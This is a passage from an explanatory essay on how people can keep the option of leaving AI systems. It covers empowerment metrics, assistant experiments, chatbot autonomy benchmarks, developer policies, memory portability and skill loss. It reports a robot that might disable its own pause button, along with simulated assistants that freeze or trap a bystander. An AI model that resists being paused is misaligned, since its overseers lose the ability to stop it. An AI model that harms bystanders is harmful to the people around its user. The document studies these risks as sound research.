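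One reason for caution is a constitutional amendment that the US Congress approved in March 1861. It would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War intervened before enough states ratified it. The amendment would have permanently guaranteed each state's control over its own institutions, harming millions of enslaved people who weren't free to leave.

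A permanent right to leave would also rule out some choices. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill had argued the opposite in *On Liberty* (1859), because the sale gives up the freedom that is supposed to justify it. Mill's position is safer here. A monk could still keep a lifelong vow if he were free to leave, although he might feel that it meant less. People who want to live in a world without superintelligence would lose more, because a permanent AI protector would be the one thing nobody could opt out of.

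Letting people amend the guaranteed right to leave is an obvious compromise, but repealing that right would be unusually dangerous. If a majority voted to repeal it, the people trapped as a result might never get another vote, so the repeal could become permanent, particularly if an AI system enforced it. The argument for allowing amendments is that one generation shouldn't bind the next, which is why Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

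That is a good reason to make the right to leave harder to repeal than almost any other law, but not to make its protector permanent. The islanders could require two votes, 20 years apart, to narrow the right, and only one to extend it to people it had missed. They could also keep the power to replace, by vote, whoever enforces it. To use that power, they would need to be able to count the votes themselves and run the boats until the replacement was ready.

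## AI designed to keep people's options open

Votes and spare boats protect people from an AI system that already runs their world. The system can also be trained to leave people with plenty of options. Researchers who try this mostly build on a quantity called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to measure how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings.

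Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to explain the idea. Most people like to be prepared, so they would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, just as they would rather be free than in prison. Empowerment is a numerical measure of this preparedness that can be calculated without knowing what the person wants to do.

### Counting futures in bits

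The mathematics treats a person's actions as a signal and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end. If A is what she does and S is the state that follows, the information that passes between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is how uncertain the later state is, in bits, before we know what she did. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. The difference between them is I(A; S), and empowerment is the largest value it can take over all the ways she might choose her actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. A score of zero means nothing she does makes a difference she could notice.

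When the result of every action is certain, H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is largest if she is equally likely to end up in each reachable state. Empowerment is then log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of reachable states. Eight states give 3 bits, two give 1, and a single unavoidable state gives 0.

Having more actions to choose from helps only if they have different effects. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one action does something else, empowerment rises to 1 bit, because the agent can now choose between two outcomes. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If two buttons open two different doors, but each opens the wrong door one time in ten, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

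Luis's building shows what is wrong with this measure. Suppose one control panel offers him eight colours for the hall light but keeps the front door locked, while another only lets him lock or unlock the door. The first panel scores 3 bits and the second scores 1, so an AI manager that maximised his empowerment would install the first and leave him, like Raz's man in the pit, with only trivial choices.

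Looking further ahead helps, because the front door leads to many later states. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that trivial options multiply over time too. In its example, a person has three moves. One interface gives her seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets her reach any of the four goals she might have, but it allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The switches score higher on empowerment, although they leave all her goals out of reach, and adding more switches or moves widens the gap without limit.

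### Training assistants to clear the way

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the first paper to use empowerment to help real people. It began with a simulated person on a grid, boxed in by blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. One version of the assistant guessed her goal from her movements, and another moved blocks to increase the number of places she could reach.

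When she started in the middle of the grid, the guessing assistant always got her to her goal if it was one of the two the assistant was considering. If it wasn't, she reached it only 55% of the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on her goal, and she then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clues. With the empowerment version she always reached her goal, but she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the guessing assistant when it was considering the right goal.

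Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that could change their commands. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without this reward. They said the first copilot made the game easier, but there was no clear evidence that they felt more in control.

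When the reward was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the players and hovered, because a spacecraft in the air can still land in many places and landing uses up those options. People often want to give up some of their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and then can't travel to as many places on holiday. An assistant that protected their options might hinder them.

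Myers and colleagues measure how much the things a person tends to do influence what happens, rather than everything she could do. They tested their assistant with a simulated partner, not real people, in the cooking game Overcooked. It learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then add another. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method.

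Useless switches don't affect the measure as long as people leave them alone, but this creates a different problem for opting out. If Luis never uses the front door, locking it doesn't change his score. An assistant trained on this measure could remove the exits of everyone who had got used to staying in.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, whose suggestions often start well but then implement the wrong function. In the paper's user study, programmers preferred an assistant trained to empower users over a baseline assistant.

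### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals rather than states. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability *V* that she would reach it if she tried. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm, so her power is log₂ Σ*V*². Squaring favours goals she can reach reliably. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of two goals she picks has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals she picks has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

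The measure also allows for mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of *k* options picks the one she wants with probability e²/(e² + *k* − 1). Longer menus then lead to more errors.

| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.6 | −1.1 |

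Empowerment keeps rising as the menu grows, but power peaks at about six options, so a robot that maximised power would stop there.

Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on their measure in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person was going.

They expect such a robot to follow instructions and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. They also admit that if it considered itself very useful, it might disable its own pause button, because people can do less while it is paused. People who want to be able to stop a robot therefore need a switch it can't reach.

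They also suggest making the robot plan as if it might one day start acting at random, or even start reducing people's power. This would help people who want to opt out, because the robot would then have a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

Somebody still has to decide which goals to count. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive them from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This method might miss unusual goals, and if it leaves out living without the robot, the robot gets no credit for making that possible.

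### The person next to the user

A manager's AI scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, so that her colleagues can't find anywhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this example to introduce what they call bystander disempowerment. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its future than it would with an assistant that acted at random.

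The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened, for assistants with different abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left her trapped in a corner because freeing her did not help the user. The goal-inferring assistant, when it was able to freeze her, did so whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer.

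They also tried an assistant that maximised the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her own goals.

Adding the two together treats a gain to either person as equally valuable, but Heitzig and Potham's robot gives more weight to people with little power. Each person adds 2^(−*W*) to a total that the robot tries to keep low, where *W* is that person's power in bits. Someone with no choice adds 1, someone with one choice between two things adds ½, and someone with enormous power adds almost nothing. Taking away a person's last choice therefore adds ½, and no gain to a neighbour who already has such a choice can outweigh that. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*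 (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a formula of this kind from axioms, one of which is that adding an all-powerful person to a group shouldn't change the group's total power. A rule like this would suit the three tenants who want an unmanaged floor, because it stops the landlord from offsetting their loss with small gains to everyone else.

For everyday help, working out what someone wants is usually better than increasing their options. A woman who asks the way to the station wants directions, and Du and colleagues found that guessing a person's goal was faster when the guess was right. Empowerment seems more useful as a limit on what an assistant may do while it helps, especially when it might remove options that the person or their neighbours couldn't get back. Du and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods.

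### How chatbots score

These experiments mostly involve grids and games. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbot models on six behaviours they think support people's control over their lives.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a missing fact instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
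| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a learner without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and deducting points for faults, such as seven for giving a learner the complete answer. The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The o3 scores agreed with the average human rating better than individual people did, though people often disagreed with one another.

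Anthropic's models scored highest overall, but lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's). On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Several of the latest scored above 60% on asking clarifying questions, which most older models rarely did. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

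Some of these scores are hard to interpret. To avoid politics and religion, the researchers gave their imaginary users odd values, such as an attachment to palindromes, and had them weigh these against ordinary benefits such as money. A model that talks someone out of choosing a job for its palindromic name might still respect her faith. The scoring also assumes that people are better off if a chatbot declines to decide for them, but a tired user who asked for a decision may disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

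A later benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), used longer conversations. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour, but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. In 83.3% of the conversations that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the AI judge's verdict. The benchmark also covers topics such as physical health and privacy, so we can't tell from its totals whether chatbots have become better at supporting autonomy since 2025.

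### What the developers have promised

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. The company asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help learning. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because it does them good, not out of compulsion.

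OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out flattery and bars the assistant from pursuing OpenAI's revenue as an end in itself. In October 2025, the company added a section on users' ties to the real world, under which the assistant should support people's other relationships and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

Some evidence suggests that the companies can train models to follow such rules. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 that month, it reported that the new version behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. Anthropic also succeeded in making Claude less flattering about relationships. But both companies were evaluating their own models, and progress on one behaviour doesn't guarantee progress on others.

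Replies that encourage less dependence can still be warm. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a way of choosing replies that weighs support for the user's autonomy against the risk of making the user dependent or pressuring them. The method struck this balance better than standard training methods did, and its replies were about as supportive.

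Companies may still hesitate to design AI this way, because users tend to like having things decided for them. Sharma and colleagues suggest publishing comparisons of how different assistants behave, so people know what they are agreeing to, and having assistants check in with users periodically. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) proposes testing whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect what an agent does. Outsiders could run these tests without relying on the company's word, but the company could still change its rules at any time.

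### Memory that can move

Some of the difficulty of leaving an AI assistant comes from losing the information it has stored, and has little to do with how the model replies. After three years, an assistant may have stored a woman's allergies, her sister's birthday and how she likes her letters written. If she switches to another assistant, she has to explain it all again. Portable memory would make switching easier by letting her take this information with her.

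European law already gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided. Regulators have interpreted this to exclude what a company infers from the data, so someone switching assistants may get their old messages without the assistant's conclusions about them. A new company has good reason to make memories easy to import, but the market leader has much less reason to make them easy to export. American mobile phone companies resisted letting customers keep their numbers when they switched, which became possible only in November 2003, after the regulator insisted.

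Memory also makes an assistant harder to leave because it is useful. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a person's values may be less likely to distort her judgments. The better it gets at this, the more she loses by starting again with another assistant. If she wants to give up AI altogether, she needs a record that she or her doctor can read, not a file that only another chatbot can use.

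If the assistant ran on her own device, nobody could retire it as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, change its personality overnight or raise its price. But the model has to fit in the device's memory. Llama-3.1-70B, the model in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, has about 70 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 35 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. Smaller models fit on a phone but are less capable.

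A company that lets people run its model at home loses subscriptions, data and the chance to bring users back with new features. It also can't fix the model if it turns out to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves. And users may find it even harder to give up an AI companion that nobody can take away.

### Agents that owe their users loyalty

An AI agent could wait on hold with Ana's bank and search for landlords who don't score applicants. That would save her much of the time and effort it now takes to refuse other companies' AI systems, though it wouldn't help if she wanted no AI at all.

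Ana would need to trust that the agent was working for her and not for a landlord who paid its maker a commission. Doctors and lawyers have a legal duty of loyalty to the people they serve, and the American legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's data should owe them a similar duty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that makes its money from users' attention can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A loyal agent would sometimes have to tell Ana that she no longer needed it, and a company that charges a monthly fee would lose that income if she cancelled.

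Other companies may also try to keep such agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself, and it is reasonable to require that agents do. But if shops and landlords can turn away any agent they dislike, that includes the ones that bargain hardest for their users.

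Loyalty to one person can hurt the people around her, as with Yang and colleagues' bystander. If all of Ana's neighbours have agents that apply for a flat within a second after it is advertised, she will need an agent too. A duty of loyalty would therefore need limits, such as a rule that landlords accept applications for a week before choosing a tenant.

### Staying in practice

People also find it hard to stop using AI if they can no longer do the work themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths, some of them with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised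 without AI.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could turn cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is large enough to give patients reason to worry.

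Using chatbots may also reduce people's motivation. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) cites research in which people who had worked with a chatbot gave up sooner on problems they had to solve alone.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act without the agent. This needs a baseline, ideally taken before people start using the agent. A company could do this cheaply by asking new users to try a few tasks unaided and repeating the test a year later. However, the results might reflect badly on the company, and its competitors wouldn't have to publish theirs.

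The obvious remedy for skill loss is to work without the assistant regularly. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it feared that autopilots were eroding their skills. A chatbot could ask users to try the first draft themselves, but a rival that writes the draft for them will probably win customers who are in a hurry. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions, but students can turn it off whenever they like.

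Nobody knows how often people need to practise without AI, and their practice sometimes puts others at risk. If a hospital switched off its AI for one colonoscopy in ten, doctors might miss growths that the AI would have caught. They could practise on old recordings instead. Most everyday skills are much safer to practise. For example, a man who writes every third message to his wife without AI risks only some awkward wording.
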